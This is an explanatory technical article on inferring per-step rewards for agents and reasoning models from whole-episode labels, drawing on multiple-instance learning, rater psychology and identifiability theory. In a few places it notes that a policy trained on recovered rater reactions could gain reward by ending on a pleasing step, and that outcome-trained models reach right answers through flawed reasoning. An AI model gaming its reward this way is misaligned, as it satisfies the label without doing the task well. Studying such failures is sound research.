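# Recovering step rewards from labels on whole episodes as a multiple-instance learning problem

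## What does it mean to recover step rewards from episode labels?

Recovering step rewards from episode labels is a machine learning problem in which a learner receives one judgement for each whole run of behaviour and has to work out how good each step in the run was. The problem comes up wherever people find it easier to judge a result than the work that led to it.

Suppose a person asks a software agent for a museum's opening hours on a public holiday. The agent takes ten steps. At step 3 it opens the website of a museum with the same name in another city. In steps 4 to 9 it searches that website in a sensible way, and at step 10 it reports the wrong hours. The person checks the answer and marks the run as failed. The developer who wants to fix the agent knows only that the run failed, not which of the ten steps caused the failure.

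The step that looks worst may not be the one that caused the failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a real example in which a wrong click at step 12 took an agent's browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent its later steps trying to recover and making more mistakes. A method that scores each step separately by how faulty it looks tends to pick one of those later steps. The researchers call this effect downstream contamination.

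### Episodes, rewards and credit

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving feedback. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) sets out the standard terms. An agent takes an action in some state of its environment. The action changes the state, and the agent may receive a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run of behaviour. A step is one state and the action taken in it or, for a language model, one unit of reasoning or tool use.

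Write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, and $r_t$ for the step reward, meaning the value or correctness of that one step. The return of an episode with $T$ steps is the sum

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

Many textbooks add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less; setting it to 1 gives the plain sum. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees $r_t$ after each step. Here nobody sees $r_t$, and the learner gets only the episode label, a single judgement on the whole episode. The label may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one episode over another.

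Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to the episode label. The problem dates back to 1961, and Pignatelli and colleagues quote half a dozen later wordings without settling on a final definition of credit. Credit is different from reward, as one of their examples shows. An agent makes a series of choices and receives a reward of 1 only if it ends on a particular square, but its first choice alone determines whether it can get there. The first choice therefore gets the credit, even though the reward comes at the last step.

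Fault also needs a definition. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistaken action such that replacing it with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run follow correctly, would turn the failure into a success. Several steps can meet this definition. In the museum case, correcting step 3 would have rescued the run, but so would putting the right hours into step 10. The paper therefore takes the earliest decisive error as the cause, which here is step 3. This is a convention, though a sensible one for debugging.

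A developer can train a model on either kind of judgement. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe the difference by the shape of the data. Under outcome supervision, each record holds the states, the actions and one total:

$$(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T, R).$$

Under process supervision, each record also holds a reward for every step:

$$(s_1, a_1, r_1, s_2, a_2, r_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T, r_T).$$

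Recovering step rewards amounts to filling in the $r_t$ when only $R$, or something coarser than $R$, is available.

### Why anyone wants the missing rewards

Labeling individual steps takes people a long time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts find the decisive error in 184 failures of systems built from several language-model agents. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, which comes to about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about between 15% and 30% of their annotations. By contrast, a program can often check whether a run failed.

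Step rewards are attractive for training because they provide a denser signal. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models, samples several attempts at the same task, scores each attempt by comparing its outcome with the rest of the group, and assigns that score to every step of the attempt. As *My FAULT* (2026) points out, a group in which all attempts have the same outcome yields no outcome-driven signal. If eight attempts at a hard task all fail, each is exactly average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one nearly succeeded.

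Mixed groups do produce a signal, but it gives every step in an episode the same credit. Zhang (2026) reports in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that agents' episodes run from about 10 turns to more than 100. In a failed episode, one wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang allows that uniform credit, though crude, works for shorter episodes. The undeserved penalties on good steps can average out over many episodes, but this takes more averaging when episodes are longer.

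Step rewards are also useful for debugging, as in the museum case, and for checking reward models, which learn to predict human judgements so that they can supply rewards in a person's place. A developer has little to inspect if a reward model produces only a total for each episode, but if it produces a number for each step, the developer can test it on episodes written for the purpose and see which events raise or lower the score.

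### The multiple-instance problem

Researchers in a field unrelated to agents had already studied how to learn about parts from labels on wholes. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. Each staff member has a key that works, but they hand over their whole key chains without saying which key it is. The locksmith can't try the door, so he has to infer the shape by comparing the chains.

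Their practical problem was predicting drug activity. A drug molecule works by fitting into a binding site, a pocket on a larger molecule. Whether it fits depends on its shape, which changes as parts of the molecule rotate around its chemical bonds. With $n$ rotatable bonds, the number of candidate shapes grows roughly as $3^n$, although only a fraction of these have low enough energy to matter. An experiment shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape bound to the site.

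Dietterich and colleagues formalised this as follows. Let molecule $m_i$ have shapes $m_{i,1}, m_{i,2}, \ldots$, and let $g$ be an unknown function that equals 1 for a shape that binds and 0 for one that doesn't. The observed result is

$$f(m_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(m_{i,j}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a molecule is inactive, we know the label of every one of its shapes, because none of them can bind, but if it is active, we know only that at least one of them binds.

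Their test data were two sets of 92 and 102 molecules, which human subjects had classed as active or inactive by musk odour. They described each shape by 162 distances from a central point to the molecule's surface, plus four other features. The best algorithm looked for a box in this feature space that contained at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive one. It classified 89% of molecules correctly, while algorithms that ignored the ambiguity did very poorly. Nobody could check how accurately the box classified individual shapes, because only the molecules had labels.

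The labelled collection is usually called a bag and the unlabelled items in it instances, terms that Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) already used. A molecule is a bag and its shapes are the instances. The aggregation rule is the function that turns instance labels into the bag label. For molecules, one positive instance makes the bag positive, and this rule is the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) mentions work that uses a different rule, in which every instance contributes to the label, and adds that in real tasks it is hard to know which assumption fits best.

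Most current methods build the aggregation rule into the model. The model makes a prediction $p_j$ for each instance, and an operation called pooling combines these into one prediction for the bag:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{Pool}(p_1, \ldots, p_n).$$

Pooling might take the maximum, average, or sum of the $p_j$. Training compares only $\hat{y}$ with the bag label, and any error passes back through the pooling operation to the instance predictions. The choice of pooling therefore determines which instances get the correction. Maximum pooling sends it only to the highest-scoring instance, while a sum sends the same correction to every instance.

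### Episodes as bags

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early et al. (2022) made the link to reinforcement learning by observing that learning rewards from scored episodes has exactly the form of a multiple-instance problem. The episode is the bag, and its return is the bag's label. Each state-action pair is an instance, and its step reward is the instance's hidden label.

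*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar mapping for chains of reasoning by language models, except that its instances are prefixes, where a prefix is everything up to and including a given step. Once a chain contains an error, later steps build on it, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself. Whether the chain so far contains an error is still a well-defined question. The answer can change only once, from no to yes, at the first error.

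| Multiple-instance learning | Drug activity | Scored episode | Chain of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | Molecule | Episode | Complete chain |
| Instance | One shape of the molecule | One state-action pair | One prefix |
| Bag label | Active or inactive | Return | Final answer right or wrong |
| Hidden instance label | Whether the shape binds | Step reward | Whether the prefix contains an error |
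| Aggregation rule | Active if any shape binds | Sum | Wrong if any prefix contains an error |

Multiple-instance notation fits episodes exactly, but episodes are an unusual kind of bag. A molecule's shapes are alternative versions of the same thing, whereas an episode's steps are parts of a whole. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, credit this distinction to a 2008 report by Babenko. Steps also come in an order, but the simplest multiple-instance methods treat a bag as an unordered set of independent items.

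For episodes, order can change what a step is worth. Reaching a treasure may earn nothing unless the agent has already picked up a key, and a record of the agent's current position won't show whether it has. Early and colleagues handle this with a hidden state $h_t$, a running summary of what has happened so far:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the rule that updates the summary at each step. The learner now has to recover both $\delta$ and the reward function $R$. The hidden state may represent a fact about the environment, such as whether the agent has the key, or something about the person giving the score, whose reaction to an event can depend on what they have already watched.

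Dependence is especially harmful in chains of reasoning. Each prefix contains all the earlier ones, so the last prefix is enough to determine the chain's label, and a model can ignore the others. When Jia, Fang and colleagues tried maximum pooling in preliminary experiments, their model made meaningful predictions at the final prefix but gave every earlier prefix a trivial value.

The remaining difference is that step rewards may be real numbers. Multiple-instance research had taken up real-valued labels well before 2022, but they make some inferences from the drug problem unavailable. If a molecule is inactive, we know that all its shapes are inactive. If an episode's return is zero and rewards can be negative, we can't infer the reward of each step, because ten steps worth zero have the same total as five good steps cancelled by five bad ones.

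### Three goals that come apart

People who train a model on episode labels may want to predict the label of a new episode, recover the reward of each step, or obtain a good policy. Success at one of these goals is often not evidence of success at the others.

A model can label steps accurately and episodes badly, or the reverse. An example from Carbonneau and colleagues applies directly to episodes of 100 steps, under the rule that an episode fails exactly when at least one step is wrong (the any-error rule). Suppose a step classifier wrongly flags one step in every successful episode. It classifies 99% of the steps in those episodes correctly but gets every one of the episodes wrong. The reverse case is more worrying for anyone looking for faults. Flagging any step in a failed episode gives the correct episode label, so a model can label every episode correctly and still flag the wrong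 step in each failed one. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances.

Finding a good policy is yet another goal. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove a bound on the error in a policy's expected return when rewards are learned from episode totals. The learned rewards could shift value from one step to another and still satisfy this bound, provided the expected totals were nearly right. That may be enough for choosing between policies, but it would not help the developer in the museum case. Early and colleagues measured return prediction, reward prediction and agent performance separately. On two of their five tasks, agents trained on the best model's learned rewards and hidden states did better than agents given the true rewards and hidden states.

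A policy can also get good outcomes without taking good steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on final answers alone with models trained on worked solutions, using grade-school arithmetic problems. One outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators found at least one reasoning mistake in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. The annotators disagreed enough to make both figures rough, and the plausible ranges overlap.

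In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the outcome labels used in training, which is a more hopeful result for recovering step rewards. The researchers called this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be peculiar to their dataset.

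## Which rule links the steps to the label a person gives?

A learner that has only episode labels must assume something about how the steps produced them. Take a software agent that has to book a train ticket for Friday. It finds the timetable, picks a suitable train, enters Saturday as the travel date, fills in the passenger's name and pays. Suppose the five steps, judged one at a time, are worth

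$$r = (2,\; 2,\; -3,\; 1,\; 2).$$

A rater gives the whole episode one label, $Y$. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, write the general case, leaving out noise, as

$$Y = \sigma(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_T),$$

where $\sigma$ is the aggregation rule. Their theory takes $\sigma$ as known. With human raters, it is usually a guess.

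### Six rules, one episode

Let $e_t$ equal 1 if step $t$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the ticket episode has $e = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. The common candidates then give these labels:

| Rule | Formula | Label for the ticket episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | 4 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | 0.8 |
| Any-error | $\max_t e_t$ | 1 (failed) |
| All-success | $\prod_t (1 - e_t)$ | 0 (no success) |
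| Worst step | $\min_t r_t$ | −3 |
| Sum with a hidden state | $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_t)$ | −1 |

In the last row, the hidden state $h_t$ records whether the form has the right date. Once the date is wrong, filling in the name is worth 0 and paying is worth −2, because the money buys a useless ticket. The total is $2 + 2 - 3 + 0 - 2 = -1$. Early and colleagues use this rule for episodes in which order matters.

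All-success is the any-error rule with the labels reversed. Ren and Xie use it for tasks in which every stage has to work and the developer wants to maximise the label itself. Under the sum rule, they treat the label as a noisy measurement of the return. The choice of rule also changes how many labelled episodes a learner needs, sometimes enormously.

Episode length also affects the rules differently. Adding a sixth step with a reward of 0.5 raises the sum to 4.5, lowers the mean to 0.75 and leaves the worst step at −3.

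Under other rules, the label depends on several steps together. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of detecting a traffic jam in a photograph, where each car is a positive instance but one car doesn't make a jam. A rater might likewise forgive one clumsy step but fail an episode with five.

A learner built on the wrong rule can fit the labels and still get the steps wrong. If the rater reports the worst step but the learner treats the label as a sum, it has to find five rewards that add up to −3, although the true ones add up to 4, so it will have to score some good steps too low. The mistake may go unnoticed even if the learner predicts labels accurately. Carbonneau and colleagues cite a review by Foulds and Frank, who found that algorithms that assume several instances determine the label also did well on the musk data, where a single binding shape is supposed to be enough.

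### Why reasoning needs prefixes

Jia and colleagues treat prefixes as the instances because a step's own correctness becomes unclear after the first mistake. For example, they print a chain that counts the ways to seat 14 delegates in a row. Its third step multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. Its fourth step gives 3,104,400 as the final answer. The fourth step follows from the third but its conclusion is false, so careful annotators could disagree about whether to mark it correct.

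Prefix labels avoid the question. Let $y_t$ equal 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error anywhere. Extending a chain can't remove an error from it, so

$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_T) = y_T .$$

If the first error is at step 3 of 5, the prefix labels are $(0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$. The position of the first error, if any, determines the whole sequence, so a five-step chain has only 6 possible sequences of prefix labels, compared with 32 if the steps were labeled independently. Human annotators marked this position in PRM800K, a collection of about 40,000 solutions to math problems.

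The drawback is that prefix labels hide any mistake after the first. If the chain already contains a mistake, the last label is 1 whether or not step 5 adds another. This matters little for a proof, which a single error invalidates, but more for an agent that makes several unrelated mistakes, all of which a developer would like to fix.

### How people judge extended experiences

Psychologists have tested, mostly with pain, whether people judge an experience by adding up its moments. If they do, extra pain at the end can only make the experience worse. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this with 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree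 but remained unpleasant. After both trials, he chose which one to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though the short one involved less total pain. Among the 21 whose reported discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so they knew the difference in duration but didn't use it when choosing.

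The peak-end rule accounts for this result by predicting the overall judgement from the most intense moment and the last moment, regardless of duration. In the ticket episode, the most intense step is worth −3 and the last is worth 2, so averaging them gives −0.5, a seventh label for the same five steps.

A person who reads an agent's transcript judges the episode from outside. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman that is closer to this situation. The subjects saw a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. Peak and end together explained 94% of the variance in their judgements, and duration added only 3%. The subjects judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. A sum rule predicts the opposite, since the final 4 raises the total from 15 to 19. The average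 of peak and end falls from 8 to 6, but the plain mean also falls, from 5 to 4.75.

Later studies do not clearly separate those two explanations. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.581 between peak-end scores and overall evaluations. The plain average predicted those evaluations about as well, and duration had essentially no effect. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both pleasant and violent scenes. Averages over the whole film predicted their overall ratings better than peak and end did. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict people's later ratings, but the total did not.

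Some studies suggest that people give extra weight to what happened last. Ariely (1998) found that ratings of painful experiences depended mainly on the final intensity and on the trend over the second half. He also found that duration mattered when the intensity changed over time. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the making of an experience*, proposed that the combining rule depends on how much people perceive the experience as a single whole. If that holds for transcripts, a display that splits an agent's run into subtasks could change the label even if the steps stayed the same.

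All these experiments are about feelings. The effects may be smaller when someone checks an agent's work, because they can scroll back and follow a checklist. The plain sum still looks like a poor default for human scores of episodes that differ in length, partly because a score from 1 to 5 can't keep growing with the number of steps.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Preferences raise a further possibility. The usual model assumes that a person who compares two segments, or stretches of behaviour, tends to prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. In an environment without chance, the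 regret of a segment $\sigma_i$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_i) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

Suppose each step costs 1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal, so that $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 and leave three to go, which gives a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps directly away also cost 2 but leave seven to go, for a regret of 4. The sums are equal, although almost anyone would prefer the first segment. Knox and colleagues turn regret into a probability of preference with the logistic function:

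$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}} .$$

In this example, the first segment wins with probability 0.98. The summed-reward model gives it 0.5.

The researchers then collected preferences from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. They measured how well each model predicted held-out preferences by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, the summed-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model is clearly better, but a loss of 0.57 means it gave people's actual choices a probability of only about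 57% on average, so much of their behaviour remains unexplained.

The objection has less force for whole episodes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a follow-up on steering raters towards the rule that a learner assumes, restates that the two models coincide when segments share a starting state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Regret is then a constant minus the return, so both models rank episodes identically. The models differ again when raters compare excerpts, starting points vary or chance affects the outcome. The general form of regret depends on each action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

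The regret rule also assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for work they couldn't do themselves. *SP3O* (2026) takes a middle position, assuming only that raters understand where the behaviour they are watching is likely to lead.

The choice of model changes what the recovered step values mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people's preferences follow regret but the learner assumes they follow summed reward. The learner then recovers each step's advantage, which is how much worse the action was than the best one available. In the example, every step towards the goal would get 0, although its true reward is −1. These values are wrong as rewards, but a developer looking for faults might prefer them.

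### Raters and long agent transcripts

Recent studies of agent transcripts mostly measure whether raters agree, and raters given specific criteria can agree very well. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators independently judged 216 runs by computer-use agents against safety criteria written for each case, and they gave the same verdict on 210 (97%). Both worked on the project and had experience with agent safety, so this is close to a best case. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which used a looser format, three annotators scored 100 conversations with a travel agent from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The paper calls such judgements inherently subjective and treats the disagreement between people as an approximate limit on how closely an automated judge could match them.

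Agreement leaves the aggregation rule open. Two raters who both overlook an early mistake because the run ended well will agree perfectly.

Reading runs is laborious, and researchers have reduced the work in ways that affect the labels. For *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed only runs in which a language model acting as judge had already flagged at least one error, because reviewing the rest would have meant searching for errors from scratch. This procedure can remove false alarms, but it can't find errors in the unflagged runs. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers were supposed to work without knowing the model's verdict, but the file for each run included it, and they were told to ignore it at first. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the model judge caught 92.2% of the runs with hallucinations, and 79.7% of its alarms were correct.

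*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a bias in model judges towards the longer of two transcripts, even when the extra steps add nothing. People in the pain experiments mostly ignored how long an episode lasted, so a developer who replaces human raters with a model may also be changing the aggregation rule.

### How labels break the rule

Under the any-error rule, successes give the most certain information, because every step in a successful episode must be correct. That inference fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, as in the solutions that Uesato and colleagues found. A learner that applies the rule would treat every mistake in such a solution as a correct step.

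Failure labels can mislead too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a language model annotated 96 agent runs taken from collections of failures, and that one of those runs had a correct final answer and only a procedural fault. An agent can also do everything right and fail because a website is down, in which case the any-error rule wrongly implies that at least one step was an error.

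Corrected errors cause a different problem. Suppose the ticket agent notices the wrong date at step 4 and changes it before paying. The ticket is right, but the prefix labels are still $(0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$ because the record still contains the mistake. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted reasoning and judging only what remains after each step. The labels would then be $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ and agree with the outcome, but they could now change from 1 back to 0 as well as from 0 to 1. The researchers present this as a conceptual extension and train their model only on reasoning without such corrections.

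Raters also miss errors. Suppose a rater notices each error with probability 0.8, independently of the others. An episode with one error then passes 20% of the time, while an episode with three errors passes 0.8% of the time. The false passes therefore fall mostly on episodes with a single error, which are the most useful for identifying the step at fault.

How often such violations occur depends on the source of the labels. A human label depends on what the rater noticed and how they combined it. An automatic answer check applies a consistent rule, but only to the final answer, so it misses any earlier error that did not change that answer. With synthetic labels, the experimenter chooses the step rewards and the rule, and a program computes the label, so the rule holds unless the experimenter adds noise. Early and colleagues used synthetic labels on all five of their main tasks, citing the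 cost of experiments with people.

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues combined human judgments of steps with a rule applied by a program. They took the human annotations in PRM800K, labelled a solution as wrong if it contained any marked error, and then discarded the error's position. Good results on such data show that a method works when the any-error rule is true. They are weaker evidence that it works on labels from answer checks, although the researchers also trained on those labels and tested how much deliberately corrupted labels hurt performance.

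### Can a hidden state absorb the rater's habits?

Early and colleagues respond to some of these objections by arguing that a model can learn a rater's habits from the labels if its hidden state tracks the rater's mood or memory of the worst moment so far.

The reply is stronger than it first appears. Let $G_t$ be the label the rater would give if the episode stopped after step $t$, with $G_0 = 0$, and define each step reward as the change it causes:

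$$r_t = G_t - G_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = G_T = Y .$$

If the hidden state can store enough information, any labelling habit that depends only on the episode's contents, including the peak-end rule, fits this form.

The trouble is what happens to the step rewards. A peak-end rater who watched the ticket episode would hold the running judgements 2, 2, −3, −1 and −0.5. The rewards that reproduce them are

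$$(2,\; 0,\; -5,\; 2,\; 0.5).$$

The recovered step rewards add up to the rater's label exactly. But they give nothing for picking a suitable train, which was worth 2, and give 2 for typing a name into a form with the wrong date. The model has recovered the rater's reactions, and a policy trained on them would get more reward by ending on a pleasing step.

A hidden state also can't account for lapses that leave no trace in the episode, such as a rater looking away at step 3. The experiments by Early and colleagues didn't test using the hidden state to model the rater's psychology. In all five main tasks, the hidden information was a fact about the environment or the agent's past, such as whether the agent had collected a key. The equations are the same for a missing key and for a rater's preference for episodes that end well, so a developer can't tell from the labels alone which of the two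 the model has learned.

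## When do episode labels determine the step rewards?

With unlimited labelled episodes, a learner that knows the aggregation rule can average out any noise in the labels, but several sets of step rewards may still fit the labels equally well. The step rewards are identifiable if only one set fits. Whether they are identifiable depends on which steps occur together and on how much a step's reward can vary with its context in the learner's model.

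### Adding up step rewards

Under the sum rule, every label is a linear equation in the unknown rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, set up these equations for tasks with a finite number of state-action pairs. Call steps that share a reward a step type. Let $D$ be a table with one row per episode and one column per step type, in which each entry counts how often that type occurs in that episode. If $r$ lists the rewards of the types and $G$ lists the labels, then

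$$G = D\,r .$$

Take three episodes, AB, BC and AC, with returns 3, 5 and 4:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3\\5\\4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r_A\\r_B\\r_C \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the three equations counts every reward twice and gives 12, so the three rewards add up to 6. Subtracting each label from 6 gives C = 3, A = 1 and B = 2. The first label alone would also have allowed A = 0 and B = 3. The three labels together determine the rewards because they cover the same steps in different combinations.

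In general, the labels determine the step rewards exactly when $D$ has full column rank, meaning that $Dv = 0$ only for $v = 0$. If two reward vectors $r$ and $r'$ both fit the labels, then $D(r - r') = 0$, so full column rank implies $r = r'$. Without full column rank, some nonzero $v$ has $Dv = 0$, and adding any multiple of $v$ to $r$ leaves every label unchanged.

This happens if A and B always occur together. Their columns in $D$ are then identical, so the learner can raise A's reward by any amount and lower B's by the same amount without changing the fit. If AB returns 3, the rewards for A and B could be (1, 2), (3, 0) or (−50, 53). More episodes won't help unless A and B occur in different proportions in at least one of them.

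The labels still determine A + B and, more generally, any weighted sum of rewards whose weights are a linear combination of the rows of $D$. A model can therefore predict the return of every new episode that contains A and B together, even though its separate values for A and B are arbitrary.

Nothing in the output of a standard method gives this away. Efroni and colleagues estimate the rewards by regularised least squares:

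$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G .$$

The small positive constant $\lambda$ makes the formula work even when $D$ lacks full column rank. After $n$ copies of episode AB with return 3, the formula gives both A and B the value $3n/(2n + \lambda)$, which approaches 1.5, although the true values are 1 and 2. The penalty on large rewards causes the equal split, and more copies of AB don't correct it. Efroni and colleagues also prove that $\hat r$ is close to the truth, but their measure of closeness gives hardly any weight to errors that cancel within every observed episode. This measure suits their aim of finding a good policy.

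### States, time and shaping

In the ABC example, a step of type A has the same reward wherever it occurs. This assumption doesn't hold in many tasks, and dropping it creates ambiguities that more episodes can't remove.

In the simplest case where episode labels don't determine the step rewards, all episodes have $T$ steps and a step's reward may depend on its position. Every episode has exactly one first step and one second step, so the learner can add 5 to the reward of every possible first step and subtract 5 from that of every possible second step without changing any episode's total. More generally, the learner can add a different constant at each position as long as the constants sum to zero, which leaves $T - 1$ of them free. Efroni and colleagues rule out these changes by assuming that a state-action pair has the same average reward at every position.

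A second ambiguity involves states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what a designer can add to a reward function without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential, an arbitrary function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

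where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel along an episode, leaving only the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If both of these are zero, the return stays exactly the same.

For example, suppose an agent opens a form, fills it in and pays, and each of these three steps is worth 2. Give the starting state a potential of 0, the open form 5, the completed form 1 and the final state 0. The step rewards change as follows:

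$$(2,\; 2,\; 2) \;\longrightarrow\; (2+5,\; 2-4,\; 2-1) = (7,\; -2,\; 1).$$

Both versions add up to 6. The differences between them also cancel in any other episode with the same first and last states, so a learner can't distinguish the two versions and may score filling in the form as a mistake.

The rank condition therefore fails in some tasks when the learner gives every state-action pair its own reward. If the task is deterministic and all episodes start in one state, end in another and can pass through at least one state in between, shaping always gives a nonzero $v$ with $Dv = 0$, so $D$ cannot have full column rank. The ABC example avoids this problem only because its rewards are shared across contexts.

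Random transitions remove some of this freedom. If an action can lead to either of two states, and the learner must give it the same reward in both cases, the two states must have equal potentials.

An expert's behaviour doesn't fully determine the rewards either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, it identifies them only up to shaping and up to changes on steps the expert never takes. Scores narrow the rewards down slightly further. For example, shaping with a potential that is 5 at the start and 0 at the end lowers every return by 5, which changes the scores but not the expert's behaviour.

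### What preferences leave open

A preference depends only on the difference between two returns, so the rank condition applies to differences between rows of $D$. In the ABC example, knowing the return differences exactly gives B = A + 1 and C = A + 2, but A could be anything because each episode has two steps, and adding a constant to every reward raises all three returns equally.

The constant matters when episodes differ in length. With the true values 1, 2 and 3, the one-step episode C is worth as much as AB. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes C worth 2 and AB worth 1, while adding 4 makes C worth 7 and AB worth 11. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the practical version of this problem, in which a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the end of the task. If a learner has compared only episodes of equal length, those comparisons can't show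 whether it has introduced such a bonus.

Even the exact differences require an assumption about the rater. Ren and Xie assume that the probability of preferring one episode follows a logistic curve in the difference between returns, with a fixed steepness. If the steepness is 1 and raters prefer the first episode 73% of the time, its return is higher by 1. If the learner doesn't know the steepness, it can't tell large rewards judged by noisy raters from small rewards judged by careful ones. Raters who make mistakes at a known rate reveal how much the returns differ, while a rater who never makes a mistake reveals only which return is higher.

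Labels from a new environment can resolve ambiguity in the reward that more labels from the same environment can't. For rewards built from features of the agent's path, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited ideal feedback leaves ambiguity unless the feature differences between possible episodes cover every direction that matters to the reward. It illustrates this with two small grid worlds that arrange the same two kinds of cell differently. Feedback from the first layout recovers a reward that works in both, but feedback from the second leaves an ambiguity that can produce bad behaviour in the first. A test on 200 random layouts confirmed that the ambiguity depends on the layout.

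*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that rewards are easier to identify if people's preferences follow regret than if they follow summed reward. This fits the earlier example, where steps towards and away from a goal had equal summed reward but different regret.

Whether these ambiguities are harmful depends on how the learned reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares data sources with uses of a learned reward by identifying which changes to the reward leave each one unaffected. Data are sufficient for a given use if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same. The table applies this test to the cases above, for a nonzero constant $c$.

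| Change to the step rewards | Do scores reveal it? | Do preferences reveal it? | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $c$ at one time position and subtract it at another, with episodes of fixed length | No | No | No |
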